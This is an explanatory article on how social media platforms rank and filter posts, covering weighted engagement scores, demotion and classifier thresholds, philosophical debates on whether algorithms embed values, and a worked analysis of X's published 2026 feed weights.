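# Values in social media ranking and filtering algorithms, and whether these systems are moral agents

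## What do ranking and filtering systems on large platforms do?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X hold far more posts than any user could view, so they use software to choose which posts each user sees and in what order. A ranking system scores the posts a user could see and orders that user's feed by score. A filtering system blocks or removes some posts and puts others behind a warning. Researchers usually call the ranking system a recommender system, a term that also covers software that suggests films on Netflix or products in online shops.

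Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) reports that each of the company's more than two billion users has more than a thousand posts that could appear in their feed. Most people stop scrolling long before the end. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Instagram's report that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The order of a feed therefore determines much of what people see, even on a platform that removes nothing.

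In the 2000s, users of Facebook and Twitter (now X) saw posts from the accounts they had chosen to follow and had no button for resharing them. Resharing later let posts spread from person to person through the network. In 2016 Twitter introduced a ranked feed, and ByteDance launched TikTok, whose main feed depends very little on whom a user follows. Narayanan describes this history as a move from subscription to network to algorithm, and adds that almost every platform mixes the three.

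### One post's path to a screen

Suppose a woman posts a complaint about a new cycle lane, and a neighbour who follows her opens the app an hour later. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, divides what happens in between into four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

Filters check posts against the platform's rules and remove those that fail from the pool of posts a user might see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, excludes flagged posts before ranking. X, according to its published code, also runs a visibility filter after scoring.

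Candidate generation cuts the remaining pool, which can hold billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand. The method has to be fast, and it can be crude because it only selects posts and does not order them. The complaint enters the neighbour's pool because he follows its author. It enters a stranger's pool only if the software finds a link between the post and the stranger's past behaviour. Facebook also excludes from its recommendations any content that breaks its Recommendation Guidelines or its site-wide Community Standards, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. A post can therefore be allowed on Facebook but not qualify for recommendation to strangers.

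Ranking begins with predictions. For Facebook's feed, Meta runs thousands of signals through more than 100 prediction models. The signals include the reader's past likes and comments, the time of day, the topic of the post and even the phone's battery level. One model estimates how likely the neighbour is to comment on the complaint, another how long he will look at it, and another how many further comments it will attract if he shares it. According to Narayanan, most of these models base their predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they have responded to many of the same posts, and posts count as similar mainly if many of the same users have responded to them.

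Most of the predictions concern engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A company may care more about advertising income or whether users will still be content in a year, but it has no good way to trace either back to the choice of a single post. Engagement can be measured every time a post appears on a screen, so engineers use it as a stand-in. The choice of stand-in can affect what people post. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and video makers responded with misleading and sexualised preview images. The company then switched to expected viewing time. Platforms also predict things other than engagement. Meta surveys users on whether a post was worth their time and trains models to predict the answers.

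These predictions are not very accurate for any one person. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. He attributes this to people being unpredictable. In his view, the systems are powerful in aggregate, because they are good at finding posts that will appeal to very many users or to a particular small group.

The platform next combines the predictions into one score. In the common design, engineers give each action a weight, the number by which the software multiplies the predicted probability of that action, and the score is the sum:

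score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Actions that signal displeasure, such as reporting a post, can have a negative weight. The table compares the complaint with a friend's holiday photo, using invented numbers. A like always has a weight of 1 and a report a weight of −20, and only the weight of a reply changes.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
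|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle-lane complaint | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The neighbour sees the complaint first when replies have the higher weight and the photo first when they have the lower one. The posts, the neighbour and the predictions are the same in both cases.

Re-ranking adjusts the resulting order to space out posts by the same author, mix topics and insert advertisements. Staff can also intervene at this stage. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite leaked TikTok documents on "heating", in which employees push chosen videos into users' feeds until the videos reach a set number of views.

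### Ranking, demotion and removal

A post can appear low in a feed simply because other posts scored higher for that reader. A platform can also demote a post, which means reducing its reach because of a judgement about the post or its author, while leaving it up. Removal takes the post down for everyone. If the platform in the example halved the complaint's score from 0.30 to 0.15, the complaint would fall below the photo, which scored 0.18. The neighbour could still find the complaint by scrolling further.

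According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the company demotes content it considers problematic or low quality, including "borderline" posts that come close to breaking a rule. The strength of the demotion can depend on the software's confidence in its prediction and on how often the author has broken rules before. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* record that in July 2025 the company dropped fourteen categories of demoted content, including low-quality comments and sensationalist health content.

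A mild demotion can greatly reduce the reach of a post that spreads by resharing, since people who don't see the post can't reshare it. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that any user would see it. A 10% cut in that chance barely changed the post's total reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. He attaches no importance to the exact figures, which come from a simplified model, but the simulation shows why a post's author would struggle to predict the effect of a demotion. The author would also struggle to notice one, because followers can still see the post and the reach of ordinary posts varies a lot anyway.

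### Written rules and trained models

Programmers have two ways to tell a computer how to treat a post. They can write a rule, such as "hide any post containing this word". Or they can collect examples, choose a measure of error, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples well. Nobody writes the pattern that a trained model ends up using, and engineers often cannot state it in words.

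Facebook has used both a hand-tuned formula and machine learning to rank items. Its 2010 formula, EdgeRank, gave an item higher priority the closer the user was to its author, the more weight its type carried, and the newer it was. Engineers set the weights by hand, guessing, for example, that photos interest people more than text. Facebook later replaced the formula with machine learning, which could learn from records of users' activity that one user prefers photos and another prefers events.

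Even in trained systems, people decide which actions a model should predict and how much each one counts. Some newer rankers use a neural network to produce the score directly, with no visible weighted sum. Moehring and colleagues explain that even then, designers first write rules that assign a value to each past action, and the network learns from examples labelled with those values.

Filters also use trained models. A classifier estimates the probability that a post belongs to a category, such as hate speech or spam, and the platform sets a threshold above which it acts. With a threshold of 0.9 for hate speech, the platform removes a post at 0.92 but not one at 0.85. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 removes more hate speech, but also more posts that aren't hate speech. A platform can set several thresholds for one classifier, demoting posts at a moderate probability and removing them at a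 high one. It can also use the estimate as an input to the ranking system, which in Narayanan's view blurs the line between moderation and recommendation.

### Six example systems

People use terms such as "the algorithm" for very different kinds of software, and a claim about one kind may not hold for another. The following sections use six examples as test cases.

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts only, newest first. The software takes a list of those accounts and sorts their posts by time. Facebook offers a version in its Feeds tab, with advertisements added. Moehring and colleagues point out that this design rewards accounts that post constantly.

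A list of banned words is about the simplest filter. Staff write the list, and the software blocks any post that contains a word on it. It does this regardless of context, so it blocks a news report that quotes a banned slur as well as a post that uses the slur as an insult.

Platforms use databases of known illegal images to block copies. Once people have identified an image as illegal, most often because it shows the sexual abuse of a child, software stores a short numerical fingerprint of it (a hash). The platform computes the same kind of fingerprint for every new upload and blocks the upload if it matches one in the database. Commonly used fingerprints still match after an image is resized or compressed, but this method does not catch illegal images that nobody has identified yet.

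Developers train a hate-speech classifier on a large set of posts that human raters have labelled as hateful or acceptable. The classifier then estimates the probability that a post no rater has seen is hateful. Unlike the word list, it can respond to the words around a slur, and it can make mistakes that no one anticipated.

A trained engagement ranker placed the cycle-lane complaint. It learns from records of what users did with earlier posts, predicts what they will do with each candidate post, and orders the candidates by a weighted sum of these predictions. In its basic form, it scores each post by the response it is likely to get from this one showing.

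A recommender trained by reinforcement learning chooses what to show, receives a number as a reward, and gradually shifts towards choices that bring more total reward over many showings. Suppose the reward is minutes watched. Video A would hold a user for five minutes, after which she would leave. Video B would hold her for three minutes and lead her to a second video for four more. A system that counts only the immediate reward picks A, but one that adds later rewards picks B, even if it counts each later minute at 90% of its value, since 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, which is more than 5. Learning such effects from real users is difficult, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists optimisation for long-term outcomes among the field's open problems.

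### Three disputes

People who agree on these mechanics still disagree about the values that the systems carry. Stray and colleagues define values as what a person or group considers important in life, and Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) holds that no feed is neutral, because every feed algorithm favours some idea of good content, even if that is only content that gets more views. Others think the software mostly reflects its users. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2018 that wherever the company draws the line, people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the rules, and he called this a "natural pattern". Moehring and colleagues reject the word "natural" because ranking by engagement rewards authors for making such posts, and the platform chose to rank that way. Zuckerberg could be right about what readers respond to, and Moehring and colleagues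 could also be right that giving those responses so much weight is a decision.

People also disagree about what kind of thing these systems are. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* uses the label "AI" in its title, and *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, suggests that recommendation algorithms are probably the type of AI that most shapes people's online experience. The label fits a trained ranker more easily than a list of banned words, though much depends on how AI is defined. A separate question is whether these systems are agents. An agent acts towards goals, whereas a tool only serves the goals of whoever uses it. A moral agent is an agent whose acts can be right or wrong and which, on most accounts, others can hold responsible. A recommender that gives up minutes of use now for more minutes later looks more like an agent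 than a sorted list does, but people disagree about whether it has goals in the sense that agency requires.

The remaining dispute is over who is responsible for the results. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of recommendation algorithms, because those effects depend on how software, readers and authors interact. If he is right, some harms may fall into a responsibility gap, where blame seems appropriate but no person meets the usual conditions for it. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy are sceptical of claims that these systems are uncontrollable. They think companies benefit from presenting their feeds as something they can influence but never fully control, because they can then take credit for the benefits and avoid responsibility for the harms. Courts now face the question too. STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), a paper for judges from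 a public-health programme at Harvard, treats feeds as products that companies design to maximise viewing time and advertising revenue. On that view, a court should separate the design of the feed from the posts in it before applying the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, or Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

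## What does it mean for an algorithm to have a value built in?

An embedded value is a judgement about what is good or important that a system's design favours, no matter who uses it. Philosophers of technology have long debated whether such values exist, usually with bridges, knives and guns as examples. Their answers also apply to social media feeds, though some fit better than others.

### The neutrality thesis

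According to the neutrality thesis, only people have values, and a tool is neither good nor bad in itself. The same knife can be used to peel an orange or kill someone. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the thesis in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Bridges and computer programs don't endorse anything, so on this definition they can't have values.

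Pitt knows that this comes close to settling the question by definition, so he adds two arguments. First, he argues that nobody can find the value in the object. He is responding to the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black people who needed buses to reach the beaches. Pitt imagines a blueprint that gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and says nothing in it would mark the height as a prejudice and the depth as ordinary engineering. Second, he argues that nobody could say whose value it was. Virginia Tech's football stadium might represent prestige to the university's president and a professional career to a player. Likewise, one engineer may give replies a high weight in a ranking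 algorithm in the hope of more conversation, while a colleague supports the same weight because it will sell more advertising.

Pitt accepts that engineers make value judgements all the time. He thinks so many of these judgements go into any artefact that it is uninformative to call the artefact value-laden.

His critics think he is looking for the wrong thing. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness, and not the act of endorsing it. He adds that a purely physical description of an artefact leaves out its function, and so fails to describe it as an artefact. Similarly, the number 10 in a ranking formula means nothing by itself, but if its function is to make a predicted reply count ten times as much as a predicted like, it reflects a view about which posts deserve attention. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*,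 argues that people can find values by asking what a feature is for. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats keep people from sleeping on it, so they are evidence of the city's attitude to the homeless.

Miller also answers the charge of triviality by arguing that attitudes to race in America have changed a great deal since Moses's day, but on Winner's account the bridges still block buses. This argument applies more strongly to a feed's trained classifiers than to its weights. An engineer can change a weight in minutes, but a classifier may stay in use after everyone who chose its training data has left the company.

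### Values that nobody planned

Historians dispute Winner's story about the bridges. Heyndels considers this a minor problem, because the neutrality thesis holds that artefacts cannot embody values, so a merely possible counterexample would refute it.

Winner also gave an example without a prejudiced planner. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. By Winner's figures, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. He thought the machines researchers produced favoured large growers because the two groups had served each other's interests for so long, not because anyone had plotted against small farmers.

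Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought this kind of analysis to software. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) they call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they sort biases by where they come from:

- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes, and it can enter a system without anyone noticing. Loan software that marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods carries on an old practice of lenders.
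- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from a method that ignores context. If an airport's software ordered waiting planes alphabetically by airline, the same companies would always take off first.
- Emergent bias appears after release, when the users or their circumstances change. Suppose a flight-booking system lists first the journeys that a single airline can complete. The rule is fair while every airline in the system flies domestic routes. Once foreign airlines join, which need a partner for the domestic leg, the same rule pushes them down the screen.

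The booking system is a ranking system, and its rule became unfair without anyone changing it. Because the definition includes the word "unfairly", anyone who alleges bias has to measure a difference between groups and then argue that the difference is unjust, which no measurement can show.

### Choosing between errors

Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson ask when a designer cannot avoid making a value judgement. They say an algorithm contains an essential value judgement if and only if designers with different values would have a rational reason to design it differently, everything else being equal. An algorithm that alphabetizes words contains none, because every list has one correct order.

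Their main example is medical software that estimates the volume of blood in a heart by separating the light pixels in a scan from the dark ones. The boundary is blurred, so a programmer has to pick a brightness threshold, and nothing in the image determines the correct one. A different threshold gives a different volume and, in borderline cases, a different diagnosis. The choice affects how often the software raises a false alarm and how often it misses a disease, and people can reasonably disagree about which mistake is worse. A doctor treating a patient may prefer false alarms to missed cases, while a scientist gathering data may prefer the reverse.

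Whoever sets the threshold of a hate-speech classifier faces the same kind of choice. Kraemer and her colleagues recommend that designers leave such choices to users where possible and otherwise make them easy to see. This works for a doctor, who could have a setting for which error to prefer. On a public platform, it is less clear who should control that setting, because the person who writes a post and the person it insults would choose differently.

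They also warn that programmers reuse tested components as black boxes, and that the specifications rarely record which kind of error the makers preferred. The builders of new systems then adopt that judgement without knowing it.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel separates three things people may mean by a system's values. Intended values are the ones its designers hope to serve, and realised values are the ones its use brings about. A value is embodied, his term for embedded, only if someone designed the system for that value and the design serves it when people use the system properly.

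A sea dike embodies safety, because engineers built it to prevent floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, even if its makers meant it to. A single crash doesn't show that a self-driving car embodies danger, since misuse or exceptional circumstances may have caused it.

Michael Klenk objects to the role of designers' intentions in van de Poel's account. Observers can't see a designer's intentions, and can't reliably infer them from the product, because many purposes can lead to the same design. Records help only up to a point, since a second manufacturer can copy a product exactly for its own reasons. If two platforms ran identical ranking code, one to foster friendship and the other to sell advertising, the systems could embody different values on van de Poel's account.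 Large products also have many designers, whose aims may conflict. Klenk's deeper objection is that an account based on the original intentions fixes a product's values when it is created, although people often use old products for new purposes.

Van de Poel can reply that design continues after release. Users who find a new use for a product and teach it to others have in effect redesigned it, and engineers continually redesign live systems.

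Klenk's own account replaces intentions with affordances, a term from psychology for what an object allows someone to do. A flat surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler. Klenk proposes that an artefact embeds a value if it gives some people, in some conditions, an ability that we have reason to welcome or oppose. This definition could produce far too many values, since even a spoon gives some people the ability to kill. Klenk therefore asks how many people would have the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. He concedes that nobody is likely to define "normal" without relying on further value judgements, so some of the disagreement remains.

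### Three hard cases

The accounts lead to different conclusions about three kinds of system. The first is the chronological feed. The second is a ranker whose makers give replies a high weight because they want friendly conversation, but get angry arguments instead. Critics describe Facebook's 2018 change to its feed in roughly this way. The third is a classifier with a bias that nobody chose. For example, a classifier might learn to mark posts in one dialect as hateful more often than similar posts in standard English because human raters had done so.

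| Account | Newest first | Friendliness that became anger | Bias learned from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | No value in the software | Only the makers and users have values | Only the raters and makers have values |
| Winner | Political if it gives one group an advantage | Political if it gives one group an advantage | Political, much like the harvester |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Technical bias, if the disadvantage to some authors is unfair | No bias unless some group suffers unfairly | Pre-existing bias |
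| Kraemer and colleagues | Depends on how one describes the task | A judgement that replies matter | A judgement in the threshold and the choice of data |
| van de Poel | The value its makers designed it for, if it delivers | Neither friendliness nor anger | No bias embodied, but a failure to embody fairness |
| Klenk | Several values, good and bad | A negative value, if provocation reliably brings reach | Fits only with some stretching |

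Choosing a chronological feed, which people often present as the neutral alternative to a ranked one, is a value judgement, even though sorting posts by time is not. The test that Kraemer and her colleagues propose explains the difference. Sorting by time has one correct answer, as alphabetical order does. But a platform has to decide which posts a user sees first, and designers who care most about close friends or reliable news have good reason to choose another order. Stray and colleagues make a related point about recommenders. Designers can't use a rule against false news to decide which true news to show, for example, so they also need some idea of what is good.

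A newest-first feed also predictably favors people who post constantly or while their followers are awake. Friedman and Nissenbaum could compare this to the alphabetical queue of planes, but they would have to show that it is unfair, and a reader who wants the latest news may not agree. Klenk's account also covers benefits, such as letting readers catch up and know when they have finished, at least if they follow fifty people and not five thousand. The feed therefore isn't neutral, but its values are few and anyone can work them out from the rule.

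The ranker that produced anger is the hardest case for van de Poel. Its makers intended friendliness, which it doesn't deliver, and it delivers anger, which nobody designed it for, so it embodies neither. He accepts the same result for a similar case, a recommender that unintentionally encloses its users in filter bubbles. He responds that designers who see a harm recur acquire a duty to design against it, and that until they do, the system fails to embody the opposite good. This reasonably explains what the makers did wrong, but it describes the ranker less well, because the ranker rewards provocation whether or not its makers have found out.

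Klenk's account addresses this more directly. If provoking people reliably reaches more of them, and ordinary users can do it, then the ranker embeds something we have reason to oppose. The value can also change on this account while the code stays the same, because people who post need time to learn what the formula rewards. Heyndels reaches a similar conclusion through the idea of function. He holds that an artefact can be value-laden because of its harmful functions, whether or not its makers intended them.

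Friedman and Nissenbaum's account fits the learned bias best, because their category of pre-existing bias includes bias that nobody intended. In Miller's older example, early colour film captured light skin better than dark skin, and photo laboratories calibrated their colours against a picture of a white woman. Miller takes this as evidence of tacit judgements about whose needs mattered. The dialect bias could have a similar history. Someone chose the raters, and someone checked the classifier's overall accuracy without checking it for each dialect. Designers with other priorities would have acted differently, so those choices reflect a value judgement even though nobody wrote the pattern the model learned.

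Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023) argue in *Mapping Value(s) in AI* that some of a system's values arise while it is running, from its interaction with its surroundings, so even a complete record of what the designers believed would not include them. A ranker that engineers retrain every day on users' clicks is an example. Van de Poel also notes that an adaptive system can lose a value its designers gave it, and he concludes that people have to keep monitoring and redesigning such systems.

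Klenk's account fits this case less well, because the classifier gives speakers of the dialect no new ability and makes them less likely to be heard. One could say that it gives the platform a cheap way to remove posts, but that description leaves out the harm to the speakers.

### Telling an embedded value from a mere effect

A speed bump and a pothole both slow down cars, but only the speed bump has that function. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) takes this contrast from Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson, who use it to argue that artefacts can be moral agents. Brey rejects that conclusion but agrees that artefacts are often not neutral. They can influence what people do, and they can also make an outcome better or worse without influencing anyone's behaviour. For example, he considers a computer network that gives extra bandwidth to some users at random less just than one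 that treats all users equally. A feed distributes attention similarly, so it may raise questions of justice even where it changes nobody's behaviour.

Function is therefore good evidence of an embedded value, but an artefact's function can be hard to establish. According to Miller, an artefact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain features to perform it well, and has those features for no other reasonable purpose. The bars on the bench may well meet this condition. A ranking weight rarely will, because a company can nearly always give a second reason for it, such as that replies show interest. Miller's condition is only sufficient, so failing it doesn't prove that the value is absent.

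Experiments can provide better evidence for a feed, because engineers can change one part of the design and leave the rest alone. A platform could lower the weight of a reply, as in the cycle-lane example, for a random half of its users. If they saw much less anger than the other half, the weight would be part of the cause. Researchers could test the dialect bias in a similar way, by giving the classifier pairs of posts that differ only in dialect, then retraining it on corrected labels and checking whether the gap in its results closes.

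One such result would not be enough. The effect should also recur in ordinary use, since an angry week during an election is weak evidence about the formula. But it need not appear with every audience. Low bridges could keep poor people from the beaches only because poor people travelled by bus, and Winner's argument was about the bridges in that setting. It also helps to know whether another workable design would have avoided the harm, and whether the makers knew about the harm. Their knowledge doesn't change what a ranker makes easier or harder to do, but it matters a great deal to an account based on intentions. Winner wrote that the unintended consequences of technology are usually "not not intended", and that description fits well when a company measures a harm and keeps the formula.

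Pitt could accept the results of any experiment of this kind and still say that the values belong to the people who set the weight. His critics would agree that people set it, but would add that the weight keeps favouring some posts over others whatever its users want, and that embedding a value doesn't have to mean more than this.

The larger obstacle for outsiders is access, because only the platform can change its weights. Rieder and colleagues propose studying a closed system such as YouTube's through the general technical knowledge its engineers draw on, the conditions in which they work, and whatever researchers can learn about the finished product. They also treat a company's choice of what to disclose and what to withhold as evidence about its values.

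## How do value judgements get into a feed's ranking formula?

On 13 August 2026 X published the working settings of its "For You" feed, including the weights used to rank posts. The feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. X had also released code in January and May, but those versions showed how the calculation worked and left out the numbers. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, wanted outsiders to audit the ranking code and criticise it.

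The calculation is the same kind of weighted sum as in the cycle-lane example:

score = Σ (weight × P(action))

P(action) is the probability that a particular viewer will take an action on seeing the post, and Σ means "add up over all the actions". X's neural network, Phoenix, supplies the probabilities. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for every post. The table shows the main weights as listed by Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the release. The zero for profile visits comes from a marketing agency's note, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The agency's figures agree with Antipov's, and so do those in the trade publication Social Media Today, apart from rounding.

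| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in other ways | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an outside link in the post | 0.2 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
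| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Some of the judgements are easy to see. The network predicts whether the viewer will visit the author's profile, but the formula gives that prediction a weight of zero. Each second of viewing time adds 0.004 to a post's score, so it takes 125 seconds to add as much as a like predicted with 100% probability. The table includes only actions the viewer takes in the app, so if a post spreads a false rumour about a shopkeeper, the formula doesn't count the harm to her. Her reaction counts only when the software is ranking her own feed.

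### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The weights multiply probabilities, and the sum contains no count of the likes or reports a post has already received. Soon after the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Social Media Today made a similar mistake when it described some of the weights as points "per action". X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct the error.

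Suppose a post has 468 likes and one report, and a viewer has a 0.05 chance of liking it and a 0.00004 chance of reporting it. The chance of a like adds 0.025 to the post's score for this viewer, and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.009. The score would differ for a viewer with other probabilities. The existing likes and report matter only if they change what the network predicts. According to X's code comments, as Antipov relates them, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and it counts for ranking only if the post reached that person in the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have much less effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that such a campaign could still work through moderation or other systems outside the formula.

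The figure of 468 is a ratio between changes in probability. If the chance of a report rises by 0.001, the chance of a like has to rise by 0.468 to keep the post's score the same. If a viewer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reporting a post, the report term subtracts 2.34 from the score, more than four times what a like that was certain would add.

X's engineers explain that the weights reflect both how much the company values an action and how often people take it. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report. At those rates and with the actual weights, the predicted report subtracts less than half of what the predicted like adds. If a report had a weight of −0.5, equal and opposite to a like's, it would almost never change the order of a feed.

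The weights reflect both X's priorities and how often people take each action, so the table isn't a plain list of those priorities. Copying a link has forty times the weight of a like partly because few people copy links. Muting an author has nearly twice the weight of blocking one, which could mean that X takes mutes more seriously or only that mutes are rarer. An outsider would need the average frequency of each action to tell which. But frequency alone doesn't determine the weights. For predicted reports to count as much as predicted likes on average, their weight would have to be more negative than −500, and X chose a weight less than half that size.

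### How one weight reorders two posts

Suppose two posts are candidates for a viewer's feed. Post A is a photo of someone's new kitchen, and post B is a taunt aimed at people who cycle to work. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights for likes and "not interested" are X's weights from August.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
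|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the kitchen | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0568 | 0.0168 |
| B, the taunt | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.1736 | −0.0264 |

With X's reply weight of 5, the sums are:

A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001 = 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0432 = 0.0568

B: 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.05 − 43.2 × 0.002 = 0.01 + 0.25 − 0.0864 = 0.1736

The taunt scores three times as high as the kitchen post, although the viewer is one-fifth as likely to like it and twice as likely to dismiss it. Nearly all of the taunt's points come from replies. With a reply weight of 1, the kitchen post ranks higher and the taunt's score falls below zero. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 2.08.

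Even if every probability in the table were exactly right, an engineer would still have to choose whether to set the weight above or below 2.08. Someone who wants a feed full of conversation would set it higher than someone who wants a calm one. The choice of weight is therefore what Kraemer and her colleagues call an essential value judgement.

Treating all replies as one action is another value judgement. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of the company's older code, points out that a hostile reply had the same weight as a supportive one, and it attributes the spread of conflict to this design rather than to intention. The negative weights only partly correct for hostility. In the example, the taunt's higher chance of "not interested" lowers its score by 0.0432 relative to the kitchen post, but its higher chance of a reply raises it by 0.20. A Stanford-led study of X,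 described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), finds that the feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

### Adjustments to the score

X designed Phoenix so that candidate posts cannot affect one another's predictions, which keeps a post's score the same whatever else is in the batch. The network therefore cannot lower a post's score for following two others by the same author. X's engineers handle such cases with rules that run after the predictions are summed.

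The software first moves negative totals, such as the taunt's −0.0264, into a narrow band just above zero. It keeps them in order, so these posts still rank below every post with a positive total. Without this step, some later rules meant to lower a score would raise it. For example, multiplying −0.0264 by 0.75 gives −0.0198, which is a higher score.

The next rule limits how much of a feed one author can take up. The author's best-placed post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. In general, the software multiplies the score of the author's nth post by

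0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

The rule reflects a judgement that variety matters even when a viewer would happily keep engaging with one author's posts. According to the agency's note, it applies only to posts in the same batch, so it doesn't penalise authors who space out their posts.

X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so a stranger's post must score a third higher before the multiplier to tie with a followed account's post. This gives the viewer's decision to follow someone some weight beyond what the network predicts from behaviour. The advantage is small. If the taunt came from a stranger and the kitchen photo from a followed account, the taunt would drop to 0.1302 and still rank well ahead. X applies the same multiplier to replies and reposts by followed accounts, which favours original posts.

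If two users follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the change in July 2026. He said the ranking had lacked data on mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). The bonus reflects a judgement that a conversation between people who know each other is worth more than one between strangers, and its size sets how much more.

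In the example, if the viewer and the person who posted the kitchen photo follow each other, the photo's score rises to 0.2068, above the taunt's. But the bonus multiplies the chance of a reply, so it adds the most to posts from friends who provoke the most replies. If the viewer and the person who posted the taunt also followed each other, the taunt would score 0.9236. A designer who only wanted people to see more of their friends could have added the same fixed amount to the score of every friend's post.

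Other rules promote new authors, reduce repetition and accommodate advertisers. X can lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if it has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. A further step gives up some of the total score to make the feed less repetitive, with a setting of 0.65 on a scale where 1 would mean that only the score counts. After ranking, the software can move ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones. X's separate visibility rules can also keep a post out of the feed, whatever its score.

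### Are hand-made features gone?

In January 2026 X said it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A feature is a piece of information given to a model. Engineers used to devise many features by hand, such as how often a viewer had replied to an author in the past month. A heuristic is a rule of thumb written by a person.

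On a narrow reading, the first half of the statement describes a real change. X explains that Phoenix learns what is relevant to a user from the sequence of that user's past likes, replies and shares, without engineers designing features for relevance by hand. Nobody at X has to do the guesswork that Facebook's engineers did for EdgeRank. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI.

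But the same document contains the weighted sum. The network learns the probability of a reply, but people decide that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. People also choose which actions to predict. X claims to have removed "most heuristics", which is consistent with keeping the rules on repeated authors and strangers that the document lists as separate steps. Six months after that statement, X added a new heuristic, the mutual-follow bonus, because, according to Bier, the system was missing something.

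X may choose the weights by experiment rather than by judgement. A company can test different weights on random groups of users and keep those that perform best. Somebody must still make a value judgement about how to measure performance, for example by minutes of use, advertising income or survey answers.

Later changes to the weights suggest that people do adjust them by hand. X changed the weight of "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Both changes increased its magnitude by exactly 10%, which looks more like an engineer's decision than the result of a training procedure. At the beginning of December, the weight was −55.72.

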